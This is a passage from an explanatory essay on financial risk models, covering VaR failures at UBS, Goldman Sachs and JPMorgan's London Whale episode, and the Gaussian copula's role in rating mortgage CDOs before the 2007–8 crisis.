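Jorion's side had argued that VaR would have prevented the 1994 bankruptcy of Orange County, a Californian local government that had borrowed heavily to bet on interest rates. Taleb replied that a clerk with an abacus could have spotted the excessive borrowing. An investor with ten times as many assets as capital goes bankrupt if the assets fall by 10 per cent, and nobody needs to estimate a probability to see that. Instead of using VaR, he wanted risk managers to list what the firm would lose if particular prices moved to particular levels, without attaching probabilities.

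Taleb's argument about alibis was a prediction, and his argument about estimation error rested largely on his own experience as a trader, so neither was conclusive in 1997. The banks' results ten years later were a better test.

### UBS's clean record

In the third quarter of 2007 UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99 per cent level. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report in the trade magazine *Risk*, described them as the bank's first since 1998. Jorion compares the yearly totals that five banks reported.

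| Bank | VaR level | Expected exceptions a year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| UBS | 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 |

In 2008 UBS reported 50 more. Jorion concludes from the 29 exceptions in 2007 alone that its risk management system was flawed, and nobody could seriously dispute that. But there was already reason to distrust the model before the crisis. An accurate 99 per cent model has a 99 per cent chance of getting through any one day without an exception. If the days are independent, the chance of getting through nine years, or about 2,250 trading days, is

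0.99²²⁵⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 1.5 in ten billion. If the clean run started only in 1999, the chance is still about two in a billion. Large losses tend to cluster, so the days are not really independent and the true chance is higher. It would have to be millions of times higher to make the record unremarkable.

A single year without exceptions at the 99 per cent level proves little, since an accurate model has one about 8 per cent of the time. Bear Stearns's 2006 record of no exceptions was far more suspicious because the bank used a 95 per cent VaR. An accurate model at that level has about a three in a million chance of no exceptions in 250 independent days.

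UBS's model had presumably been overstating everyday losses. If returns were normally distributed, a VaR about one and a half times the correct figure would have given an even chance of nine years without a loss above VaR. The traffic-light test treated this as an error on the safe side, but a model that is too high in calm markets can be too low in a crisis, particularly if it reacts slowly. UBS used five years of data, so in 2007 most of that data came from a period of rising house prices and quiet markets. Jorion shows that even a one-year average fell behind the volatility of American shares from the middle of 2007, when the faster RiskMetrics type of estimate was already rising.

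A model that reacts to every bad week requires a bank to find more capital just when capital is hard to raise, which is a reason to want a slower one. Jorion had argued in an earlier article that capital requirements should be reasonably smooth over time. Campbell writes in *The risk of value-at-risk* that reported VaR rose sharply at most of the world's large banks during 2008, while exceptions soared. The models eventually responded, but the banks already held the positions by then.

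On the Basel scale, 29 exceptions would raise a bank's multiplier from three to four, increasing the capital it must hold for trading risk by a third. For UBS, that increase would have applied to a figure that hardly reflected its most dangerous holdings.

### The mortgage securities that VaR missed

Those holdings were mostly the safest-looking parts of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgage securities and other debts and divide the income into layers called tranches. The lower tranches take the first losses. UBS kept the top, or "super senior", tranches of the CDOs it created because they paid too little interest to attract many buyers. By the summer of 2007 it held about $50 billion of them. Rating agencies had rated them AAA, using models of how likely borrowers were to default together.

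In April 2008, UBS published a report to shareholders on its losses. The report summarised a longer investigation by the bank's own lawyers and internal auditors, with help from outside firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission held a separate inquiry, and its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's conclusions, which might otherwise seem self-serving.

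Jorion uses the shareholder report to explain how the positions passed the bank's risk controls. To calculate VaR, a bank has to link each holding to market prices that have a recorded history. UBS linked its AAA mortgage tranches to the yields on ordinary AAA company bonds. But a company with a AAA rating usually weakens slowly, whereas a top tranche can lose its protection suddenly once losses have wiped out the tranches below it. The price history contained no such sudden loss. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, another *Risk* article, says that the bank's VaR and stress tests both relied on five years of "relatively positive growth".

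The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that staff regarded the super senior tranches as "VaR neutral", so key internal reports left them out. The tranches were like the loan with a 0.8 per cent chance of default, whose VaR stays at zero however much the bank lends. A limit on the face value of such positions might have made up for this, but most business lines had none. The tranches also needed very little regulatory capital, and each earned so little that the trading desk had to hold many of them to make a worthwhile profit.

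Reports to senior managers also left out any position that the bank considered hedged. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. On a $1 billion holding, such a hedge would pay at most $40 million, yet the reports omitted the whole $1 billion. Until August 2007 senior managers had no overview of the bank's total exposure to risky American mortgages. UBS eventually wrote off about $21.7 billion on the super senior tranches. It reported a net loss of 4.4 billion Swiss francs for 2007, which it attributed almost entirely to American housing, and a further net loss of 20.9 billion francs for 2008.

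VaR alone does not explain the losses. The Commission said that no single factor did, and it described cheap internal funding, an ambitious growth plan and poor data systems. The top executives relied mainly on stress tests, which estimate what the bank would lose in a given bad scenario, and these were also far too optimistic. Staff had considered harsher assumptions and discarded them as unrealistic. Even the bank's research analysts, who published plenty of pessimistic material on mortgages, did not expect AAA securities to lose value.

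All these checks depended on a AAA rating meaning the same for a mortgage tranche as for a company bond, so they failed together. The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risks for bonuses. The managers thought the positions were safe, and in the spring of 2007 some planned to ask for higher VaR limits so they could expand.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

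In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its main hedge funds, Global Equity Opportunities, had lost 27 per cent of its value since the start of the year. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The financial blogger Felix Salmon objected in *One Question for David Viniar* that markets had been volatile but not outrageously so.

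Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the probability of such losses under a normal distribution in *How unlucky is 25-Sigma?*. By their figures, which Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* quotes, a loss of seven standard deviations would occur once every 3.1 billion years. A move of 25 standard deviations would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, roughly the chance of winning a lottery 21 or 22 times in a row at odds of one in 2.5 million each time. The only sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong, as it was for the 27-standard-deviation fall of October 1987.

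The words "several days in a row" are even harder to explain than the number. Under the RiskMetrics formula, a single move of 25 standard deviations makes the volatility estimate 6.2 times as large, so an equally large move the next day counts as only four standard deviations. If Viniar meant the remark literally, the volatility estimate he relied on had hardly changed after the first day's loss. He may only have been exaggerating, but the remark still presents a loss as bad luck on a scale that no manager could have prepared for, an explanation Taleb had predicted a decade earlier.

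Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, was later more candid. He wrote in the *Financial Times* that if events calculated to happen once in 20 years happened much more often, the assumptions behind the calculation must have been wrong (article reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *Lloyd Blankfein in FT*).

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase came through the crisis with a reputation for excellent risk management. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of spare deposits. From 2006, a CIO team in London also traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. During 2011 the derivatives portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion in net face value. It grew so large in early 2012 that other traders nicknamed the unknown buyer the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase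 Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructed what happened from emails, recorded telephone calls and interviews, although the London traders refused to take part.

The bank used a one-day VaR at roughly the 95 per cent level. On 16 January 2012 the CIO exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. The bank remained over its limit for four days. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer then approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to the request, a new model for the CIO was nearly ready and would cut its VaR by 44 per cent.

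On 30 January the bank approved the new model and applied it from 27 January. For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. Risk managers had recommended lowering the CIO's limit to $70 million when the new model was introduced, but the bank left it at $95 million. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion. On 6 April the new model put the CIO's VaR at $68 million, within the limit, while the old one would have put it at $192 million.

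The traders had good reason to want a lower figure, because head office had told the CIO in December to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate a bank's capital requirement. The head of the trading team proposed a reduction of $13 billion, of which $7 billion would come from changing models and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio. When the CIO exceeded its VaR limit, the unit's chief risk officer told his counterpart for the whole bank that the new model was the most important remedy.

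The bank denied that it had changed the model to give traders more room, and there was a respectable case for changing it. Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who designed the replacement, thought that the old model overstated risk, because losses should have exceeded VaR on about 5 per cent of days but had not done so once in the previous year. He was right to be suspicious. If the model were accurate and the days independent, the chance of a year without such a loss would be about three in a million, the same as for Bear Stearns in 2006. But that record did not show that VaR would be too high for a portfolio that was growing so quickly, let alone that Hagan's model was better.

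JPMorgan did not test the new VaR model properly. It normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but it did not do so here. The reviewers noticed that staff would be entering data into spreadsheets by hand and asked for an automated system, but they approved the model without waiting for that system, which was never put in place. Hagan, who designed the model, worked for the traders and had not designed a VaR model before. He spent hours each day copying figures between spreadsheets.

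The spreadsheets also contained mistakes. JPMorgan's inquiry found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as Hagan had intended. This halved the result and, according to the inquiry, probably halved the volatility used in the calculation, which reduced VaR. Hagan had expected his method to give higher figures, if anything, and appeared surprised when investigators told him that it had cut VaR by half on the first day.

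Backtesting was unlikely to catch the problem quickly, because a backtest compares VaR with the profits and losses that traders report. From late January the London team valued its positions at favourable prices. On 23 March the head trader estimated that the portfolio had lost $300 million at the most favourable prices and $600 million at ordinary ones, but the team reported a loss of $12 million for the day, which was well below VaR under either model.

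The bank had other warnings. Between January and April the CIO breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. A separate measure of the portfolio's possible loss in a bad year, at the 99 per cent level, reached $6.3 billion in late February. The CIO's chief market risk officer wrote that the result looked like "garbage", and later said he meant unreliable. The head of the bank's model group replied that the model had not changed and that the traders' growing positions explained the increase.

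The portfolio's reported losses were $719 million by the end of March, $2 billion in May and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. The final figure was close to the $6.3 billion warning partly by luck, since the traders added many more positions in March. Still, the warning had the right order of magnitude and came when the bank could have acted on it. On 10 May JPMorgan withdrew the new VaR model and went back to the old one.

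The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, received routine notices about the breaches and the new model but asked no questions until newspapers wrote about the trades in April. One of the regulator's model experts later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it was "no coincidence" that the model arrived just as the traders were buying more.

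### Was VaR meant for this?

Defenders of VaR can reply that critics blame it for failing at something it was never designed to do. JPMorgan defined it in its 2011 annual report as a measure of potential losses in "an ordinary market environment". On this view, a bank should use VaR to track everyday risk and other tools for disasters.

Goldman Sachs provides the best evidence for this defence. In December 2006, according to Jorion, it noticed that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR for several days in a row. It investigated, reduced its exposure, and avoided the worst of what happened to Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch the next summer. Goldman did not need VaR to predict the size of the crash, because the exceptions showed that something had changed and managers took them seriously. JPMorgan's old model also gave a useful warning in January 2012, when VaR rose because the traders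 had taken on more risk. That case is a stronger reason to stop people from replacing a measure while they are in breach of it than to reject VaR.

UBS is harder to defend in this way. If VaR describes only ordinary days, a VaR of nearly zero does not justify holding $50 billion of the tranches. Yet because their VaR was so low, UBS left them out of its main risk reports and needed little capital for them. The Basel rules encouraged this use of VaR. Capital is meant to get a bank through extraordinary losses, and multiplying a measure of ordinary losses by three gives a sensible answer only if extraordinary losses are roughly proportional to ordinary ones. Regulators have since turned to stress tests and to expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the tail.

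Banks also stretched the method from daily trading to all of their risks over a whole year, using "economic capital" models. Deutsche Bank reported that it needed 13,611 million euros of economic capital at the end of 2007, at a confidence level of 99.98 per cent, which means that losses should exceed that amount only once in 5,000 years. Jorion thinks this figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best, and accuses his own profession of "undue precision". The insurer AIG used the same kind of model to conclude that it had $15 billion more capital than it needed, but the American government later had to rescue it with about $170 billion.

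By 2009, Jorion had accepted much of what Taleb said about precision, but not his remedy, and the UBS case partly supports Jorion. Taleb wanted lists of scenarios without probabilities, but UBS already ran stress tests and threw out the severe ones. Scenarios help only if someone is willing to include a fall in the price of assets that everyone considers safe. Taleb's remark about the clerk with an abacus fits UBS better. A limit on the face value of mortgage securities would have kept the bank from accumulating $50 billion of super senior tranches, however unlikely anyone thought they were to default.

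## The Gaussian copula and the rating of mortgage securities

The Gaussian copula is a mathematical model of how likely borrowers are to default together. In the 2000s rating agencies used it to grade collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the type of security that UBS had treated as almost free of risk. Its results depend heavily on the correlation between borrowers, which nobody had enough data to estimate for mortgage securities. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities lost $290 billion. *The formula that killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009) blamed the copula for bringing down the world financial system. The copula had faults, but the agencies probably did more damage by giving it poor estimates and by treating slices of mortgage pools as if they were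 company bonds.

### Pooling and tranches

A CDO's tranches absorb losses in a fixed order, starting with the most junior. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the junior tranche has a 19 per cent chance.

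Those chances add up to 20 per cent, the same as for the two bonds, so the issuer has moved the risk around without removing any. With three bonds and three tranches, the tranches' chances of failing are 0.1, 2.8 and 27.1 per cent, and two thirds of the money is in tranches that are safer than the bonds. But if the bonds always default together, every tranche has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the same as each bond.

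Issuers did the same with thousands of mortgages at a time. About four fifths of a typical security backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) was rated AAA, the top rating. Coval and colleagues report that roughly 60 per cent of all such "structured" products had that rating, compared with less than 1 per cent of company bonds. Many investors could buy only highly rated debt, and banks needed less capital to hold it. An issuer could therefore buy risky debts that paid high interest, sell most of the pool as AAA tranches that paid much less, and keep most of the difference.

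### One shared factor

To rate a tranche, an agency needs to know the probability of each level of loss on the pool. It can't work this out from the loans' separate chances of default alone, because loans that depend on the same economy tend to fail in the same years. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed a model to solve this problem between 1987 and 1991 for a company that wanted to help banks swap loans. In *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) identify it as the first Gaussian copula model in finance, although the name came later.

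In the simplest version, loan i defaults if

√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ < N⁻¹(p)

Here M is a factor that all the loans share, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is a factor specific to loan i. They are independent standard normal variables, and the correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1. The squares of the two weights add up to one, so the left side is also a standard normal variable. Such a variable falls below N⁻¹(p) with probability p, so each loan defaults with probability p whatever the value of ρ, which affects only how much the defaults cluster.

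Suppose p is 5 per cent, which makes the threshold −1.645. For a given value of M, the defaults are independent, and each loan's chance of defaulting is

N[(−1.645 − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)]

In a very large pool, the chance factors specific to each loan average out, so the share of loans that default is almost equal to this probability. In a bad year, with M at −2, about 14 per cent of the loans default if the correlation is 0.1 and about 26 per cent if it is 0.3.

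More than 20 per cent of the loans default when the expression in square brackets is above −0.842, because N(−0.842) is 0.2. Rearranging, this happens when

M < [−1.645 + 0.842 × √(1 − ρ)] / √ρ

The right side is −2.68 for a correlation of 0.1 and −1.72 for 0.3. A standard normal variable falls below those values with probabilities of about 0.4 and 4.3 per cent. A tranche that loses money only after a fifth of the loans default is therefore more than ten times as likely to take losses at the higher correlation, even though the expected number of defaults is the same.

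An error in p can matter just as much. If p is really 10 per cent, the chance that more than a fifth of the loans default rises from 0.4 to 6.3 per cent at a correlation of 0.1. If the correlation is also really 0.3, the chance is 14.6 per cent, about 40 times the original estimate.

The correlation is especially hard to estimate because a large number of loans does not make up for a short history. Ten thousand mortgages followed for ten years provide 100,000 observations of borrower-specific factors but only ten of M, the factor common to all borrowers. If none of those years included a national fall in house prices, the data contain almost no direct evidence of how such a fall would affect defaults.

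### Li's paper and its cautions

Vasicek's model gives the chance that a loan defaults within a single period, but not when it defaults. David X. Li's *On Default Correlation* (2000) removed this limit by modelling the time until each borrower defaults. Li had trained in actuarial science, where researchers were studying "broken heart" syndrome, the tendency of people to die sooner after losing a spouse. To price annuities for couples, these researchers used a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. According to MacKenzie and Spears, allowing for the syndrome reduced the value of a joint annuity by about 5 per cent.

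Li treated a default as a death. With a Gaussian copula, which uses the normal distribution, the chance that companies A and B both default within a year is

N₂[N⁻¹(F_A), N⁻¹(F_B), ρ]

where F_A and F_B are their separate chances of defaulting within the year and N₂ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. If each company has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and ρ is 0.3, the chance that both default is about 0.7 per cent. It would be 0.25 per cent if they were independent.

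The paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Li points out that the problem of finding a joint distribution that matches the separate ones "has no unique solution", so the Gaussian copula is one choice among many. He also notes that defaults rise in recessions, that default rates are not necessarily stable over long periods, and that rates based on market prices may differ greatly from historical ones. In 2005 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "very few people understand the essence of the model", a remark Salmon quotes.

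The choice of copula matters most for rare events. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3, a company with a 5 per cent chance of default has about a 14 per cent chance of defaulting if another company with the same risk does. If each company's chance of default is only 0.1 per cent, the 14 per cent falls to about 1.5 per cent. The rarer the defaults are under this copula, the closer they come to being independent. Other copulas can keep a strong link between even the rarest defaults, and years of ordinary data may not show which kind is right.

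### Where the correlation of 0.3 came from

Banks often estimated the correlation between two companies from their share prices. Mortgage securities have no shares, and they traded too rarely to provide a reliable series of prices. They had also defaulted too rarely for anyone to measure how defaults clustered. The rating agencies therefore relied on judgement, existing practice and their own past rating changes.

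MacKenzie pieced together the rating agencies' choices from interviews and technical reports. Standard & Poor's (S&P) released its first Gaussian copula system, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001 with a correlation of 0.3 between companies in the same industry. One interviewee said S&P chose this value partly because it gave similar ratings to the agency's previous method, which marked down debts if too many came from one industry. S&P also used 0.3 for mortgage securities. MacKenzie's sources disagree about how far statistical estimates supported this value, but the interviewee said there was too little data for a reliable estimate.

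Moody's started with a correlation of 0.22 for pairs of subprime securities and added 0.1 if both were issued in the same year. Fitch seems to have used 0.55. But Fitch ran its model separately for each year of a CDO's life, which may have cancelled out the effect of the higher correlation. Its share of CDO ratings also fell, from about 65 per cent before 2004 to about 15 per cent in 2006–7.

A correlation of 0.3 seemed cautious at the time, since a study of losses on American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found an average of only 0.06. Critics attacked S&P for assuming no correlation between companies in different industries, but MacKenzie found no one who clearly foresaw the danger of using 0.3 for mortgage securities. The 0.06 figure was probably a fair summary of those eight years. House prices had kept rising even through the mild recession of 2001, so borrowers in trouble could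 often sell instead of defaulting.

The choice had large commercial consequences. An interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to create CDOs from the lower-rated tranches of mortgage securities.

### Tranches made from tranches

Many CDOs held tranches of mortgage securities rather than mortgages themselves. These tranches were often rated BBB, near the bottom of the investment-grade range. The mortgages behind them had already been pooled and tranched once, and Coval and colleagues simulated how a second round affects errors.

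Coval and colleagues began with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money if it did. They set the correlation within each pool at 0.2 and assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. In each pool, the junior tranche took the first 6 per cent of losses, a middle tranche took the next 6 per cent, and a senior tranche took the rest. The middle tranches earned the lowest investment-grade rating. They then combined all 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. The new middle and senior tranches both earned AAA.

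The table below shows how the ratings changed when the bonds' default probability rose and everything else stayed the same. It leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Default probability of each bond | First-round senior tranche | Second-round middle tranche | Second-round senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |

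At 10 per cent, the second-round middle tranche lost half its expected payoff. The first-round senior tranche lost only 0.01 per cent, but its rating still fell because the top grades are so close together. In Fitch's historical data, the annual default rate is 0.02 per cent for AAA bonds and 0.75 per cent for the lowest of the ten investment grades. Nobody could estimate the risk of a new kind of security precisely enough to tell those grades apart with confidence.

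The simulation also understates the risk of second-round CDOs, because it treats the pools as unrelated. Real subprime pools all depended on American house prices. If many large mortgage pools share the same M, with a p of 5 per cent and a ρ of 0.3, a thin tranche that fails once 20 per cent of its pool's mortgages default has a 4.3 per cent chance of failing. The borrowers' individual luck averages out within each pool, so M alone determines whether a tranche fails, and either all the tranches fail or none do. The chance that more than half of them fail is therefore also 4.3 per cent.

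An analyst who treats these tranches as if they were separate loans with a correlation of 0.3 will put that chance at 0.09 per cent, about 50 times too low. A correlation of 0.8 gives 2.7 per cent, which is much closer.

Around 2006, a few CDO specialists at one of the rating agencies found a correlation of about 0.8 between defaults of BBB mortgage tranches. They applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages, divided the losses among simulated securities, and recorded how often the BBB tranches failed together. They never wrote up the result because they were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs and thought their method was simplistic.

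MacKenzie traces the agencies' mistake to how they divided the work. One group rated mortgage securities, mainly by asking whether a tranche would survive a disaster as bad as the Great Depression. To earn AAA, a tranche backed by risky subprime loans might have to survive the default of 40 per cent of the mortgages. This group had no explicit figure for correlation. A second group put the resulting ratings into a CDO model built for company bonds, which carry plenty of company-specific risk that pooling can reduce. Mortgage tranches have little individual risk left because the mortgages behind them are already pooled, so the agencies gave credit for the same diversification twice.

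The agencies avoided this mistake when they rated CDOs made from tranches of corporate-debt CDOs. A single group did the whole rating and ran the model on the underlying companies. These CDOs were less profitable to create, and the market for them stayed far smaller.

### Predicted and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities that S&P's model used in June 2006 with the outcomes by July 2009 of subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

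| Rating | Assumed default probability | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The periods don't match exactly, since some of the securities were over four years old and others less than two, but this can't explain gaps of 100-fold or more. The AAA tranches defaulted about 12 times as often as the model assumed, but only one in a thousand did. The Great Depression test had protected them fairly well, although many were downgraded and fell sharply in price.

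CDOs made from the lower tranches did far worse. A CDO typically suffers an "event of default" when its assets are no longer worth enough to cover what it owes on its AAA tranches. This happened to about 30 per cent of mortgage and similar CDOs issued in 2005, over 40 per cent of those from the first half of 2006, over 70 per cent of those from the second half, and over 80 per cent of those from 2007. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of the 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 fell below investment grade, to "junk".

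The probability of the BBB result depends heavily on the assumed correlation. With S&P's default probability of 0.488 per cent and a correlation of 0.3, the one-factor model gives a chance of about one in 3 million that 56 per cent or more of a large pool would default. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about one in 700. Even that is low enough to suggest that the default probability was wrong too. S&P had obtained it by scaling the default rates of company bonds to match the short, mostly untroubled record of mortgage and similar securities.

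### The traders' version and the warning of May 2005

Investment banks used the same family of models as the rating agencies but had to run them more often. As MacKenzie and Spears explain, an agency rated a CDO once, or at most a few times, so it had time to simulate 100,000 scenarios, which took S&P's system about two and a half minutes. Banks sold tranches of hypothetical pools of company debt and had to adjust their hedges throughout the life of each contract. They hedged with credit default swaps, which pay out if a company defaults. At one bank, calculating the hedges by simulation took more than 40 hours, so modellers switched to faster versions of the model with a single shared factor.

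The banks also obtained the correlation differently, from market prices. In 2003–4 they set up markets in standard tranches based on fixed lists of companies, such as 125 large North American ones. Traders could then run the model backwards to find the correlation that matched a tranche's market price. Sometimes two correlations matched it, and sometimes none did. J.P. Morgan's modellers developed a version that avoided this problem, and it became the standard. Many of the modellers whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed thought poorly of the model but kept using it, partly because banks' accounting and bonuses depended on it.

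A correlation obtained in this way matches current prices by construction but may not match later ones. In May 2005 S&P cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Hedge funds had been selling insurance on the riskiest standard tranches and buying it on the next tranche up, in proportions taken from the model. They expected gains on one tranche to offset losses on the other. But the riskiest tranches fell sharply in value while the next ones held their value or gained, and some funds lost heavily. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, report that traders called this episode "the correlation crisis".

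The episode showed that the correlation could change suddenly, but it involved company debt, and mostly derivatives specialists learned from it. There was no market in standard tranches of mortgage securities until February 2007, so the agencies had no market price against which to check their correlation of 0.3. In 2006, issuers created $307.7 billion of CDOs from mortgage and similar securities.

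### Did the formula cause the crisis?

Salmon argues that Li's formula let banks and rating agencies reduce a hopelessly complicated problem to one number. Managers who did not follow the mathematics could understand a single correlation, and almost any pool of debts could now yield AAA tranches. In his account, users took the correlation from the prices of credit default swaps, which had existed for less than a decade, while house prices were soaring. They ignored warnings from experts, including Paul Wilmott, who wrote in 1998 that financial correlations were "notoriously unstable", and Darrell Duffie of Stanford, who told banks that the model was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. Meissner, in *Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula*, lists 2009 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* that blamed the models.

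This account is right that the correlation was risky to rely on, that the data came from good years, and that people who knew the model well had called it unreliable. But it doesn't match how agencies rated mortgage CDOs. S&P's original system was a single-period model like Vasicek's, and S&P adopted Li's approach only in December 2005. Fitch kept its single-period model, and Moody's seems to have done the same. The agencies also didn't get their mortgage correlations from credit default swaps, which had no standard terms for mortgage securities until 2005. Li himself used market prices to estimate each company's chance of default over time.

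MacKenzie and Spears conclude that the central mechanism of the crisis involved simpler uses of the Gaussian copula than those on trading desks. But the rating agencies might well have awarded similar ratings without any Gaussian copula model, since S&P chose a correlation of 0.3 partly to reproduce the results of its old method. The specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 also used a Gaussian copula, the simplest one available, and it revealed the danger when they applied it to the mortgages instead of to the ratings of the tranches.

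This suggests that the inputs and the decision to rate CDOs in two stages mattered more than the choice of copula. The Gaussian copula made the results worse because it links rare defaults only weakly. But a copula with a stronger link would still have required a default probability for BBB tranches, and the agencies' figure was about a hundred times too low.

The effect of incentives is harder to assess. Issuers paid the agencies for ratings and could choose the agency that offered the highest ones. Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from rating structured products in 2006, more than from rating company bonds. Kai Gilkes, who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, told Salmon that if the agencies had allowed for falling house prices, "they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO". In emails that a Senate committee released in 2010, agency staff worried about market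 share and doubted some ratings.

MacKenzie nevertheless found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for fees. He also cites a study of the mortgage securities themselves, which found that, after allowing for differences between the loans, the share of a typical security rated below AAA fell by about a fifth from mid-2005 to mid-2007. He equates this to a drop from 24 to 19 per cent. The change is consistent with falling standards, but it is small compared with errors of 12-fold to 300-fold in the default probabilities. His evidence is limited because most of the agency staff he interviewed were CDO specialists, who may have known little about pressure on the mortgage group. Incentives could also have affected ratings without deliberate deceit, since an analyst who found 0.8 had little reason to argue for that figure when 0.5 would have been enough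 to end the business.

The ratings also affected the mortgages. The traditional buyers of BBB tranches had often examined the individual loans in a pool and demanded changes if they disliked what they saw. By 2005–6, CDOs were buying about 90 per cent of newly issued BBB tranches of subprime securities. Their managers earned fees for completing deals and needed tranches to fill them, so even lenders with poor reputations could sell their loans. MacKenzie considers it plausible, though unproven, that this encouraged worse lending, which would mean that the overconfident ratings helped to raise the default rates they had underestimated.

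One group of traders at Morgan Stanley expected American mortgages to default, and in 2006 it held $2 billion of insurance on BBB mortgage tranches. The premiums were high, so from September 2006 to January 2007 the group paid for them by selling insurance on at least $16 billion of AAA tranches of CDOs. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranches that the traders expected to fail. If the BBB tranches failed together, the AAA tranches would fail too. The traders were risking their own bank's money and earned no rating fees, so they most likely believed the AAA ratings. MacKenzie writes that a correlation trader elsewhere in the bank would have seen the problem immediately. Morgan Stanley lost $9 billion on the position and sold some of it for 7 per cent of its face value.

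## Why organisations rely on models their own experts doubt

Most of the specialists who used the Gaussian copula at investment banks knew it was a poor model. MacKenzie and Spears concluded that these specialists were not "model dopes", people who accept a model's output without thinking. They kept using the copula because their bonuses, their dealings with other banks and the approval of their banks' accountants depended on it.

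### What the copula's users thought of it

MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people, including 29 "quants", the mathematicians who build banks' pricing models. They were studying how correlation became tradable and had not planned to ask whether the copula was any good. But in five of their eight interviews with quants before the 2007 crisis, the quant volunteered an opinion of it. Their analysis concentrates on those five, because anyone interviewed later had a reason to claim they had known all along.

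Four of the five were critical, and two of them had themselves made important contributions to copula models. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, liked the model's speed and flexibility but admitted that it underestimated extreme events. One critic called it "an elaborate interpolation" rather than a real model.

The quants' main complaint was that the copula was internally inconsistent. It gives each pool of debts one correlation, which should reproduce the market prices of all the pool's tranches, but to match those prices traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. The quants also disliked how the model set prices. The Black–Scholes model prices an option at the cost of reproducing its payoff with simpler assets, so anyone who finds a different price can profit by trading on the difference. Copula prices were not tied to any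 such trade. According to one quant, they held because everyone used the same model with roughly the same inputs.

### Booking ten years of profit on the first day

Most credit derivatives lasted five to ten years, but a trader's bonus depended on the current year's profit. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for $100 million and the bank's model values it at $95 million. If the accountants spread the profit over the life of the contract, the trader gets credit for $500,000 a year and will probably leave before most of it arrives. If they recognise the profit immediately, all $5 million counts towards this year's bonus.

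The energy company Enron had booked future profits this way indiscriminately, and after it went bankrupt in 2001, regulators and auditors became suspicious of the practice. They wanted valuations to use observable inputs. Correlation could not be observed, which was a major reason why banks set up markets in standard tranches. Traders then used the copula to calculate the correlation implied by the market prices, and auditors accepted the result as an observation. This was rather circular, since the "observed" correlation existed only for someone who had already adopted the copula.

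Accountants also had to believe that a contract was properly hedged, and risk controllers judged this with the copula too. One quant said that a colleague who invented "a fantastic model" and hedged according to it might lose money for years, even though the hedges were correct, because other banks would go on setting prices with the copula. A service called Totem added to the pressure to conform. Each month it asked banks to price a set of imaginary CDOs, then showed them how their answers compared with everyone else's. Finance departments were pleased when their bank was close to the average.

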